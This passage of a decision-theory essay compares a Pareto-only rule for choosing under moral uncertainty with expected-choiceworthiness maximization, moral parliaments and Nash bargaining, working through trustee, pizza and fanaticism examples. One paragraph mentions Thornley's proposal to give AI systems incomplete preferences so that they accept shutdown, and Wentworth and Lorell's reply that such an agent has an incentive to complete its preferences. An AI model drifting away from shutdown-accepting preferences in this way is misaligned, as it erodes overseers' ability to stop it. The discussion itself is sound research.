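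Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. With all vetoes in place, the chance of ending up with anchovy is 9 in 64. It would fall to 7 in 64 if both men always gave up their vetoes, and rise to 13 in 64 if only John did. So John should always give up his veto, and David should give up his with a probability q that keeps the chance of anchovy at 9 in 64. Solving 13 − 6q = 9 gives q = 2/3.

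| Final topping | With all vetoes | With the randomized contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both men prefer pepperoni, so both gain in expectation, and nobody has to compare David's utilities with John's.

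The same construction applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. They show that an agent without strongly incomplete preferences behaves like a utility maximizer, and conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to add the missing preferences until it maximizes utility.

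This result is awkward for the Pareto-only rule. Suppose the agent applies the rule to a choice between policies, with applying the rule step by step as the baseline and the randomized contract as the alternative. The contract gives both David and John higher expected utility, so the rule permits the agent to stop applying it step by step.

### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. One is that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Someone who thought ahead while trading might accept a topping he disliked because he expected to exchange it. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, mushroom would be worth more to David and John than it would be for its taste alone, and its value would fall as their chances to trade ran out. The argument would have to use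 these changing values, and the contract would probably have to specify a policy for responding to news rather than a fixed ranking.

David and John also have to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. This is less of a problem for an agent in moral doubt. Such an agent makes the contract on behalf of all its candidate objectives, so it can use its own forecast for each of them.

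The contract is a gain only in expectation. If the offers are mushroom, then anchovy, then anchovy again, the veto would leave John with mushroom, but the contract may leave him with anchovy. A version of the rule that forbids any chance of a loss would therefore forbid the contract.

An agent can have a principled reason to distrust gains that exist only in expectation. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a consumer who has no fixed rate for trading apples against oranges. A fair coin toss will either give her four apples and take two oranges, or give her four oranges and take two apples. On average she gains one of each, which she would like. But she is certain to get one of the two results, and she prefers neither to what she has now. Lederman proposes an axiom called *Negative Dominance*, on which an agent may prefer one lottery to another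 only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with standard expected-value reasoning when preferences are incomplete.

If the trustee accepts Negative Dominance, she can't prefer the coin toss between C and D to S, because neither C nor D is a Pareto improvement on S. The pizza contract passes Lederman's test because pepperoni is a possible outcome with the contract, mushroom is a possible outcome without it, and both men prefer pepperoni. The contract is better because it replaces a worse topping with a better one, not because it averages a gain in one lottery outcome against a loss in another.

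### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that the short-sighted veto is at fault, and that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences if it plans ahead. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would accept being shut down, and this proposal prompted Wentworth and Lorell to work out their argument.

Arguments for complete preferences often use a *money pump*, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) explains is a situation in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. An agent that swaps A for G and then G for S suffers a similar loss, because S is worse than A. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that incomplete preferences permit these two swaps but don't require them. The agent can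 avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has swapped A for G may not then swap G for S.

Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up X and is then offered Y and Z. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by excluding Y and leaving Z, which it likes less than Y. But the policy excludes Y only if Y is worse than X. Z would then be worse than X too, so the agent would have had no reason to pass up X.

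Under that policy, the agent looks back at options it has turned down, which isn't enough to get a trustee from S to A. In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley proposed the *Caprice Rule*, under which the agent also looks ahead. In the terms used here, the rule has two parts.

1. Do not follow a sequence of choices that ends at x if another available sequence ends at a Pareto improvement on x.
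2. Choose freely among the sequences that remain.

If a trustee at S knows that she can reach A through G, the rule forbids her to stay at S, even without a contract, because A is better than S by both Ann's wishes and Ben's.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves formal results for a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. It permits a plan if the plan is *strongly maximal* among those still available and no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier. The first condition comes from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent rules out every option it likes less than some other, and then any option it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. When each objective scores every option, the remaining options are the Pareto-efficient ones. The second condition matters to a trustee who has moved from A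 to G and could now go to S. Neither G nor S is a Pareto improvement on the other, but when she set out, A was better than S by both objectives and wasn't better than G by both. So she may stay at G but may not go to S.

Petersen proves that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead can end up only at options that were strongly maximal when it started, and that it may end up at any of them. A similar result holds when chance decides some of what happens, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent then chooses between plans that specify what to do in each contingency. So an agent can avoid dominated plans without maximizing a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to an agent that cannot look ahead but was designed by someone who could, a case they mention.

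Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, since each choice limits later ones. Suppose a mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have walked towards the water. Similarly, a trustee who picks G over A hasn't thereby adopted an exchange rate between Ann's scores and Ben's. When unexpected options appear, past choices can settle some later ones, but Petersen proves that this effect is permanently limited.

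### What the new rule permits

The Caprice Rule gets the trustee away from S, but it also lets her stop at G. The scores are (5, 1) at G and (3, 3) at A, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and she may choose either. If she chooses G, Ben's score falls from 2 to 1, so the rule permits a loss even though it was originally meant to avoid imposing losses.

This happens because the Caprice Rule tests only for efficiency and has no baseline, so it would also let the trustee go straight from S to C. Thornley and Petersen asked whether an agent with incomplete preferences must waste opportunities. Efficiency is enough for that question, but not for an agent that wants to avoid making things worse by the objective that counts.

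The trustee can restore the protection by judging whole plans against a fixed baseline. From the plans available at S, she keeps those that end in a Pareto improvement on S, then follows one of them to the end without changing the baseline. Going through G to A passes this test, but stopping at G fails because it leaves Ben worse off than at S.

| Rule | Stay at S (2, 2) | Stop at G (5, 1) | Go on to A (3, 3) |
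|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-only, step by step | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Caprice Rule | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Pareto-only, whole plans judged against S | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Whole plans judged against S, efficient ones only | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The last row combines the two ideas. The fixed baseline excludes G, and efficiency excludes S.

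### Foresight and commitment

To follow the plan, the trustee has to know at S that A will be available from G. Suppose she has only a probability p of being able to complete the second step, and is stuck at G if she can't. Ben's expected score is then 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is at least 2 only if p is at least one half. Ann's expected score is 5 − 2p, which is always above 2. So if the trustee compares expected scores, she may sell the building when p is at least one half. If she must avoid any chance of a loss, she needs to be certain that she can complete the plan, or to have a way back to S. An agent that overestimates its ability to complete its plans could do a good deal of harm with this version of the rule.

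Foresight alone isn't enough. Suppose the trustee knows that A will be available but also that once she reaches G, she will treat it as the new baseline. She can then predict that she will refuse to go on from G, because Ann's score would fall from 5 to 3. From S, the plan would therefore end at (5, 1), so she never sells the building, just as the trustee without foresight never does.

She therefore has to be able to commit herself to the second step before taking the first. Decision theorists call this *resolute choice*, an idea from Edward McClennen. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets it as cooperation between an agent's successive selves, and proposes ways to carry it out that avoid dominated strategies without too much computation. The usual objection to resolute choice, that it can require people to act against their preferences when the time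 comes, has little force here because at G the trustee has no overall preference between staying and moving to A. She only has to give up Bewley's inertia assumption while she carries out the plan.

Commitment is harder when other people are involved. Once the trustee has sold the building, Ann has a strong interest in persuading the trustee to stop, and can argue that continuing would leave her two points worse off. A new trustee who took over then and accepted the existing arrangement as her baseline would leave Ben with the loss permanently. Someone who wanted G all along could propose the full plan just to get the first half done. A binding agreement to complete both steps would protect Ben better than the trustee's good intentions.

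### When the plan ends

A fixed baseline gives weaker protection than the step-by-step rule in one respect. Under the step-by-step rule, every gain becomes part of the next baseline, so once the trustee reaches A, Ben cannot lose his third point. If she instead keeps comparing every option with S, the rule lets her accept an unexpected offer of (9, 2), which puts Ben back where he started. It also lets her accept (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than A by both Ann's wishes and Ben's. Thornley's policy of never settling for less than an option she has turned down would rule out the second offer but not the first.

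She could make A her new baseline when the plan is complete. Ben's gain would then be safe, but if the next improvement also required a temporary loss, she would have to foresee this and make another plan. Her choices would also depend on how she divided her decisions into plans. She may both sell the building and move to A if she treats them as one plan, but may do neither if she treats them as two. Longer plans give her more chances to offset a loss in one decision with a gain in another, but they require her to predict more and keep her word for longer.

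## Comparison with maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Under the Pareto-only rule, it matters whether a change raises or lowers each candidate objective's score, but not by how much. The amounts do matter under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which selects the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of scores.

As before, let one of Ben's points equal r of Ann's. With the trustee's credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected choiceworthiness of an option x is

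0.6 × u_Ann(x) + 0.4 × r × u_Ben(x).

| Option | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| A | 3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| C | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| D | 4.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 |

If their points count equally, MEC picks C, with 6.4 against 4.6 for D. If Ben's points count more than 1.5 times as much as Ann's, MEC picks D. In every column, the Pareto-only rule allows the trustee to move from S only to A.

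MEC never picks A, whatever the exchange rate. The fair coin toss between C and D scores 5.5 by both Ann's and Ben's wishes, so its total is always higher than A's. That total is the average of the totals for C and D, so at least one of them must also have a higher total than A. MEC has no baseline, so its answer is the same whether the trustee starts at D or S.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

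The main argument for MEC is that an agent should treat doubt about values the same way as doubt about facts. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding what to eat.

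The ex ante version of the Pareto-only rule can treat the same choice differently depending on whether the agent's uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose Sophie's default is a vegetarian dish. Chicken would be 1 point better if chickens are not persons and 100 points worse if they are, and she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that they are. If her uncertainty is factual, chicken has an expected gain of 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 points, so the rule permits it. If her uncertainty is moral, chicken is 100 points worse according to one of her moral theories, so the rule forbids it.

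A defender of the rule could say, as with the trustee's doubts about the property market, that gains and losses share a scale only within a single theory. This reply works better for theories that disagree about what is valuable than for Sophie's two moral theories. Hers have an obvious common scale, because they agree about how bad it is to eat a person and differ only about who counts as a person.

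### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts certain conditions on rational choice must rank options by a weighted sum. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility for ranking lotteries.

1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
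3. *Independence*: if x is better than y, then a given chance of x is better than the same chance of y, when the alternative outcome is the same in both cases.
4. *Continuity*: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some lottery between x and z is better than y and another is worse.

The fifth condition is unanimity: if every objective ranks x at least as high as y, so does the agent. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result. If the objectives and the agent all satisfy the four axioms, unanimity holds exactly when the agent's own utility function is

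U(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where c is a constant and no weight is negative. If the agent must also prefer every Pareto improvement, all the weights have to be positive.

The trustee's coin toss shows why the sum has to be linear. Suppose another option, H, is certain to score 5.5 by both Ann's and Ben's wishes. The fair coin toss between C and D has the same expected scores, so unanimity requires the trustee to be indifferent between H and the toss. The axioms require her to value the toss at the average of her values for C and D, so she must value H at that average too. The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, so her valuation must change at a constant rate along any straight line between two pairs of scores, which is true only of a weighted sum plus a constant.

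The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Hänni and Popper point out that when two theories disagree about a single pair of options, the agent can find weights to justify either choice, but it has to use the same weights in all its choices. For instance, if the trustee prefers C to D, she must give a point for Ann more weight than a point for Ben, so she can't give up three of Ann's points to gain two of Ben's.

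### Riedener's version

Credences don't appear in Harsanyi's theorem either. *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2018) adapts the theorem to an agent unsure which *axiology*, or theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, is true. In this version, each weight separates into a probability and an exchange rate.

The method uses options whose results depend on which axiology is true. Riedener imagines a button, built by a demon, that makes an animal suffer only if a particular axiology is correct. The trustee could have two harmless buttons of this kind. One raises Ann's score by 1 point if Ann's wishes bind her, and the other raises Ben's by 0.75 if his do. Suppose the two buttons are equally good for someone with her doubts. If w is her credence in Ann, then

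w = (1 − w) × r × 0.75.

We can't tell from this equation alone whether the trustee favours Ann because Ann's wishes are more likely to count or because Ann's points are worth more. Riedener therefore also considers options with stated probabilities for the axiologies. Suppose a fair coin had settled whose wishes bind the trustee, and that 1 point for Ann would then be as good as 0.5 for Ben. Then the exchange rate r must be 2, and the equation gives w = 0.6.

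Riedener proposes understanding exchange rates between axiologies through comparisons of this kind. That gives the rates a meaning, but it won't help a trustee who has no idea how the buttons compare. Completeness guarantees an answer for every pair of buttons, and it is the assumption that a defender of the Pareto-only rule should reject.

The theorem also applies only to axiologies that obey the four axioms and rank at least one option above another. It doesn't cover a theory on which no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of telling a lie, because such a theory violates continuity.

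### From MEC to the Pareto-only rule

The Pareto-only rule keeps unanimity and gives up completeness. To see how closely it is related to MEC, suppose the agent considers every possible set of positive weights instead of choosing one. Let dᵢ be the amount by which a change raises or lowers the score on objective i. The change is a Pareto improvement exactly when

w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ

is not negative for any set of positive weights and is positive for some.

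If no dᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive for any positive weights. Conversely, suppose the sum is never negative and is positive for some choice of positive weights. Then no objective loses, because if one did, we could make its weight so large that its loss exceeded all the gains together, and the sum would be negative. At least one objective gains, because if all the scores stayed the same, the sum would always be zero.

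Moving from S to C raises Ann's score by 8 and lowers Ben's by 1, so the weighted sum 8w₁ − w₂ is negative whenever Ben's weight is more than eight times Ann's. Even if the trustee knows her credences exactly, they don't rule out such weights, because each weight is a credence multiplied by an exchange rate. If the rate can be any positive number, so can the weight. The Pareto-only rule therefore doesn't use credences once an objective is on the list.

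Danan and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. They drop completeness, slightly strengthen continuity and keep unanimity, and show that the agent's ranking then corresponds to a set of weightings. Under a technical condition, the agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x's weighted sum is at least as high as y's under every weighting in the set. If the set contains only one weighting, the agent maximizes a single weighted sum, as in MEC, and if it contains every possible weighting, the agent ranks options only by Pareto comparisons. The Pareto-only rule therefore amounts to MEC with nothing known about exchange rates, plus Bewley's inertia assumption, which keeps the agent at the baseline when options are unranked.

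### Partial knowledge of the exchange rate

A rough exchange rate was enough to justify the move from S to C, and some choices need even less precision. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If enjoying cake is one of the agent's aims, neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other, but the agent doesn't need an exact exchange rate to choose.

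Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extreme assumptions, that people's welfare is fully comparable or that it isn't comparable at all. He developed a continuum of assumptions in between. For the trustee, each of these assumptions corresponds to a range of values for r. She may make a change if it doesn't lower the weighted sum anywhere in the range and raises it somewhere. She only has to check the two ends of the range, because the sum changes at a constant rate as r increases.

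Moving from A to C gains seven points for Ann and loses two for Ben, so the weighted sum changes by 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 2r = 4.2 − 0.8r. This is positive when r is below 5.25, so the trustee may make the move if she knows that Ben's points count less than 5.25 times as much as Ann's.

| What she knows about r | Permitted from S | Permitted from A | Permitted between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | none | neither move |
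| Between 1/10 and 10 | A, C | none | neither move |
| Between 1/5 and 5 | A, C, D | C | neither move |
| Between 1/2 and 2 | A, C, D | C, D | neither move |
| Exactly 1 | A, C, D | C, D | D to C |

If she leaves S for C, she loses the guarantee that a change is no worse by the wishes that bind her. The range of rates ensures only that the expected gain outweighs the expected loss at every rate she takes seriously.

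MacAskill and colleagues apply a range in this way to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Almost everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, but it may still not be a Pareto improvement. Someone who rejects the argument may think she has good reason to spend the money on herself, and on that view giving is a loss. The Pareto-only rule then lets her keep the money, however likely it is that Singer is right.

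To estimate the stakes, they use a figure of about $3,200 for saving a child's life. It seems clearly wrong to refuse to pay $3,200 for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, and much less clearly wrong if the chance is one in a hundred. So keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as serious. Someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should therefore give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money. For credences in between, this estimate may not settle the question.

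Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) also use sets of weightings where people disagree about how much inequality matters, for example in responses to a pandemic. In *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty* (2015), Riedener extends the theorem on axiologies to cases where they are only partly comparable.

### Can theories be compared?

A critic of MEC may deny that even a range of exchange rates makes sense. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two versions of this objection. One is that theories may have such different conceptions of what makes an act choiceworthy that no common measure exists. The other is that even theories with the same conception don't specify how their scales compare.

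Makins's example shows that MEC's recommendation can depend on how the theories' scores are scaled. A lottery winner has 40% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores giving the money to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving it to her family at 10. She has 60% credence in a theory that scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so MEC favours the charity. But if we multiply the second theory's scores by anything over 33, which doesn't change how that theory ranks the options, MEC favours the family.

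Defenders of MEC reply that we can compare theories in some cases, and that anyone who argues against comparison in general would have to explain these cases away. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who gives equal credence to the view that only pleasure makes a life go well and the view that only self-realization does. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with nearly all the benefits of both. On the middle path, she gives up one cocktail on the beach compared with the first life and one morning of contemplation compared with the second. It seems clear that she should choose the middle path, although philosophers have cited pleasure and self-realization as obviously incomparable.

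Suppose each extreme life scores 100 on one view and 0 on the other, and the middle path scores 99 on both. MEC then recommends the middle path at any exchange rate between 1/99 and 99, so Rebecca needs only a very rough comparison between the views. If she already leads the life of pure pleasure, the Pareto-only rule forbids her to take the middle path, because losing even one cocktail makes her life worse on the view that favors pleasure.

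The reasons for a doubt can narrow the range further. In another of the book's examples, Sophie believes that her family's welfare matters more than a stranger's, then begins to suspect that everyone's matters equally. Suppose family members initially counted ten times as much. Equality could mean that strangers count as much as her family did, or that her family counts only as much as strangers did. The first version makes everyone's welfare ten times as important as the second. It is more plausible if Sophie's doubt arose because it seems arbitrary who is related to her, while the second is more plausible if she wanted a simpler theory.

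Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, takes a similar approach, in which the content of the theories, including the claims they rest on, determines how to compare them. This works best for theories that have much in common. It is harder to see what in a theory of rights would determine how rights violations compare with a utilitarian's units of pleasure.

MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, on which theories with the same preferences but different stakes count as different theories. Uncertainty about exchange rates then becomes uncertainty about which theory is true, so an agent can average over the possible rates and does not need a range of rates.

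Averaging, however, can give contradictory answers. Suppose the trustee thinks r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. The average is 2.75, which is above 1.5, so she should choose D. But she could equally well ask how many of Ben's points equal one of Ann's. The answer is 2 or 0.2, with an average of 1.1, so one of Ben's points is worth about 0.91 of Ann's and she should choose C. To avoid the contradiction, she needs credences about the size of both people's points on the universal scale, not just their possible ratios. If she instead used the range from 0.5 to 5, she would leave C and D unranked whichever way she asked the question.

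Makins suggests a different common scale, which is how strongly the agent itself desires each option on the supposition that a given theory is true. This scale suits someone deciding what to do with her own winnings better than it suits a trustee, since how strongly a trustee feels about Ann's and Ben's interests isn't obviously relevant to what she owes them.

### Normalization by variance

An agent can impose an exchange rate on theories that have none of their own. Variance normalization does this by rescaling the theories' scores so that each theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their average. This is meant to give the theories equal influence before credences are applied. Ann's scores for the four options are 2, 3, 10 and 1, and Ben's are 2, 3, 1 and 10. The two sets of scores have equal variance, so this method sets r at 1 and the trustee chooses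 C.

The result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether utilitarianism should count all sentient animals or only humans.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
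| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. To equalize the variances, he divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Without the rat experiments, the standard deviations are about 4.1 and 4.5. The totals are about 5.7 for the disease programme, 4.9 for the leaflets and 4.7 for the cash, so he funds the disease programme. Once someone submits the rat experiments, the first standard deviation rises to about 28.4 and the second to about 4.8. The total is now 2.45 for the cash and 2.42 for the disease programme, so Abdullah switches to the cash because of an application he was certain to reject.

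The Pareto-only rule avoids this as long as the new application doesn't change the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that MEC can avoid it too if Abdullah equalizes the variances only among Pareto-efficient options.

Equalizing the variances can still erase differences in stakes. If an agent measures variance over just two options, and two theories disagree about which is better, the gap between the options becomes the same size on both theories. The agent then always follows the theory it has more credence in, even if the choice is trivial on that theory and a matter of life and death on the other. It can avoid this by measuring variance over a much wider set of options, but it then has to decide which options belong in the set.

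### Fanaticism

MEC can also be too sensitive to stakes. It is called *fanatical* when a theory in which the agent has a tiny credence dictates her choice because its stakes are so large. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, roughly a billion times the number of humans, and this more than makes up for her low credence. Under MEC, she therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them.

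Infinite stakes cause a more basic problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If lying has a choiceworthiness of minus infinity on the second theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and MEC requires Doug to let the ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong not to save them. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and MEC gives him no way to choose between them.

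MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite stakes also cause trouble when the doubt is factual, such as doubt about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect a solution to the factual problem to work for the moral one. They also suggest treating the absolute theory as one that only ranks options, so that its scores can't overwhelm the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that it isn't completely clear that fanaticism is a mistake. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism will be too timid, letting tiny reductions in the probability of success outweigh arbitrarily large increases in the prize.

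Doug again lets ten people die under the Pareto-only rule, because the theory that forbids lying can veto the lie. The veto doesn't require infinite stakes, since it would hold even if lying were only slightly worse on that theory than letting the people die. Heiyau does better, because devoting her life to insects is a loss on the view that they can't suffer, so the rule doesn't require it. A fanatical theory can therefore only block changes under the rule, whereas under MEC it can also require them.

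### A high-stakes case

Suppose a health minister has 99.9% credence in a theory that counts only human lives, and 0.1% in a theory on which microbes matter too. The minister faces two separate decisions. A vaccination campaign would save 10,000 people but destroy microbes. Diverting money from hospitals would protect microbes but cause 10,000 deaths. In each case, let K be the value of the affected microbes on the second theory, measured in human lives.

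An agent following MEC rejects the vaccine when 0.001 × K exceeds 0.999 × 10,000, or K is above 9.99 million. The agent also diverts the hospital money when K is above that figure.

| Proposal | Stakes for microbes (K) | MEC | Pareto-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | 1 | accept | reject |
| Vaccinate | 1 billion | reject | reject |
| Divert hospital money | 1 | reject | reject |
| Divert hospital money | 1 billion | accept | reject |

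If the ordinary theory is true, an agent following either MEC or the Pareto-only rule makes two mistakes, and each mistake means 10,000 more people die. Both agents reject the vaccine when K is a billion. The MEC agent also takes money from hospitals for the sake of microbes that don't matter, and the Pareto-only agent also rejects the vaccine when K is 1.

The rule's mistake when K is 1 is much harder to defend than MEC's mistake when K is a billion. Someone who accepts MEC can say that a 0.1% chance of saving the equivalent of a billion lives is worth 10,000 lives. The rule lets 10,000 people die to avoid a 0.1% chance of a loss equivalent to one life, and it would still reject the vaccine if the campaign could save a billion people. Minor objections from unlikely theories are also far more common than claims of astronomical stakes, so an agent that follows the rule will make mistakes more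 often than one that follows MEC.

MEC is more dangerous than the Pareto-only rule when an agent can't tell whether enormous estimates are reliable. Under MEC, the minister would sacrifice up to about a million lives if K were a billion, and up to about a billion lives if persuaded that K was a trillion. The Pareto-only rule would never permit either sacrifice, because it rules out options that any theory, including the ordinary one, counts as worse.

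A range of exchange rates can avoid both mistakes. If the minister is sure that K is between 1 and a million, then for every value in that range, vaccinating raises the weighted sum and diverting the money lowers it. The minister should then vaccinate and not divert the money. If the range extends to a billion, both proposals are unranked against the baseline, and inertia again rules out the vaccine. The minister therefore needs a reason for the upper limit other than disliking what MEC would recommend without a limit.

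## Comparison with moral parliaments and bargaining

Under MEC, a theory has more influence when it assigns the options very different values. Under the Pareto-only rule, every theory on the list has the same veto, however unlikely it is. A moral parliament instead gives each theory influence in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The agent imagines a parliament in which every theory has delegates, who bargain and then vote. The agent then does what the parliament decides. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord, and described it briefly in 2009. Newberry and Ord gave the fullest statement in 2021.

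### Proportional chances voting

The trustee's parliament would have 60 delegates for Ann's wishes and 40 for Ben's. Newberry and Ord prefer a version in which the delegates decide in three steps.

1. They make whatever deals they like. They can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
2. Each delegate votes for one option.
3. Each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

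This is *proportional chances voting*. If the trustee's delegates make no deal, 60 vote for C and 40 for D. The expected scores are 6.4 by Ann's wishes and 4.6 by Ben's, the same as for the random draw used earlier as a baseline.

Proportional chances voting gives a majority a reason to compromise, because the majority might lose. Suppose there is a new option, K, which scores 7 by both Ann's and Ben's wishes. Under majority rule, Ann's delegates could impose C and score 10, so they would reject K. Under proportional chances voting, they expect 6.4 without a deal, so they prefer K. Ben's delegates expect 4.6 and also prefer K, so all 100 delegates vote for it.

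A larger majority can demand a better deal. With 90 delegates for Ann and 10 for Ben, the expected scores without a deal are 9.1 and 1.9, and Ann's side would lose by agreeing to K outright. But if all ten of Ben's delegates and 15 of Ann's vote for K, C has a 75% chance of winning and K has 25%. The expected scores then rise to 9.25 and 2.5.

Delegates agree to a deal only if it is no worse for them than the random draw. The parliament therefore resembles the Pareto-only rule with the draw as its baseline. It can undo an arrangement that the rule would protect if the baseline were the status quo. For example, if an earlier trustee took a bribe to adopt C, the parliament still gives D a 40% chance.

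Newberry and Ord don't want a lottery to leave the agent with an option that hardly any delegates support. They suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote as if chance will decide, but that the agent then takes the option with the most votes. Real politicians would notice the deception, but the agent can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. The deception protects a minority only when there is a compromise that can win the most votes. It works well when everyone votes for K, but badly for the ten delegates who bargained for a 25% chance of K, because C has 75 votes and is certain to win. If the trustee has only her four original options, no deal is available, so she chooses C and Ben's score falls to 1.

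Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises between two theories when each theory's favourite option is barely acceptable under the other. With the trustee's credences, MEC ranks K above both C and D only if one of Ben's points is worth between 0.75 and 3 of Ann's. MEC doesn't choose A at any exchange rate, but proportional chances voting wouldn't lead to A either if the delegates go by expected scores. A gives each side 3, which is less than the 6.4 and 4.6 they can expect without a deal.

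Kira's parliament would have 40 delegates for the human-centred theory, 30 for the one that includes pigs, 10 for the one that includes all animals and 20 for the ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think it would probably choose the lentil curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. But the human-centred delegates rank the curry last, so they have no reason to vote for it if dinner is the only question. The other 60 delegates could outvote them, but 30 of those 60 prefer the linguine.

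They might all support the curry if the parliament could offer something in return on another question. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes such a deal. An agent has 40% credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in a utilitarian theory that permits it. The agent gives up the meat and in exchange does more charity work than the first theory would call for.

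### The credence-weighted Nash solution

Newberry and Ord don't specify exactly which deal the delegates will make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and make the bargaining precise. Their agent chooses the option x that maximizes

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ,

where dᵢ is the score of the disagreement point on objective i and pᵢ is the agent's credence in that objective. Only options that are no worse than the disagreement point on every objective are eligible. This is the Nash bargaining solution with each gain raised to the power of a credence.

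Suppose the trustee's disagreement point is S, and she can choose any lottery between C and D. The two expected scores always add up to 11, and S already provides 4 of those points, which leaves 7 to divide. If Ann's score rises by g, Ben's rises by 7 − g, so the trustee has to maximize

g^0.6 × (7 − g)^0.4.

This is largest when Ann's and Ben's gains are in the ratio 6 to 4, so Ann's score rises by 4.2 and Ben's by 2.8. The solution is therefore (6.2, 4.8), and the trustee reaches it with a lottery that gives C about a 58% chance.

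She doesn't need an exchange rate between Ann's and Ben's scores for this. Doubling Ben's scores would multiply every product by 2^0.4, so the same lottery would come first. How finely she divides her theories doesn't matter either. If she split Ann's objective into two identical ones with a credence of 0.3 each, the product would be the same, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6.

The eligible options are those the Pareto-only rule permits, plus S and any option that scores the same as S on every objective. On the line between C and D, the rule permits every point from (2, 9) to (9, 2). The Nash solution selects one of these points, using the credences only for that choice. If the trustee were 99% sure that Ann's wishes bind her, it would select (8.93, 2.07). Ben's expected score would still be above 2, whereas MEC at a one-for-one rate would select C and lower his score to 1.

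Bargaining from S starts with the same set of options as the Pareto-only rule, so it also stagnates whenever S is Pareto-efficient. If the trustee couldn't use lotteries, bargaining from S would lead her to A.

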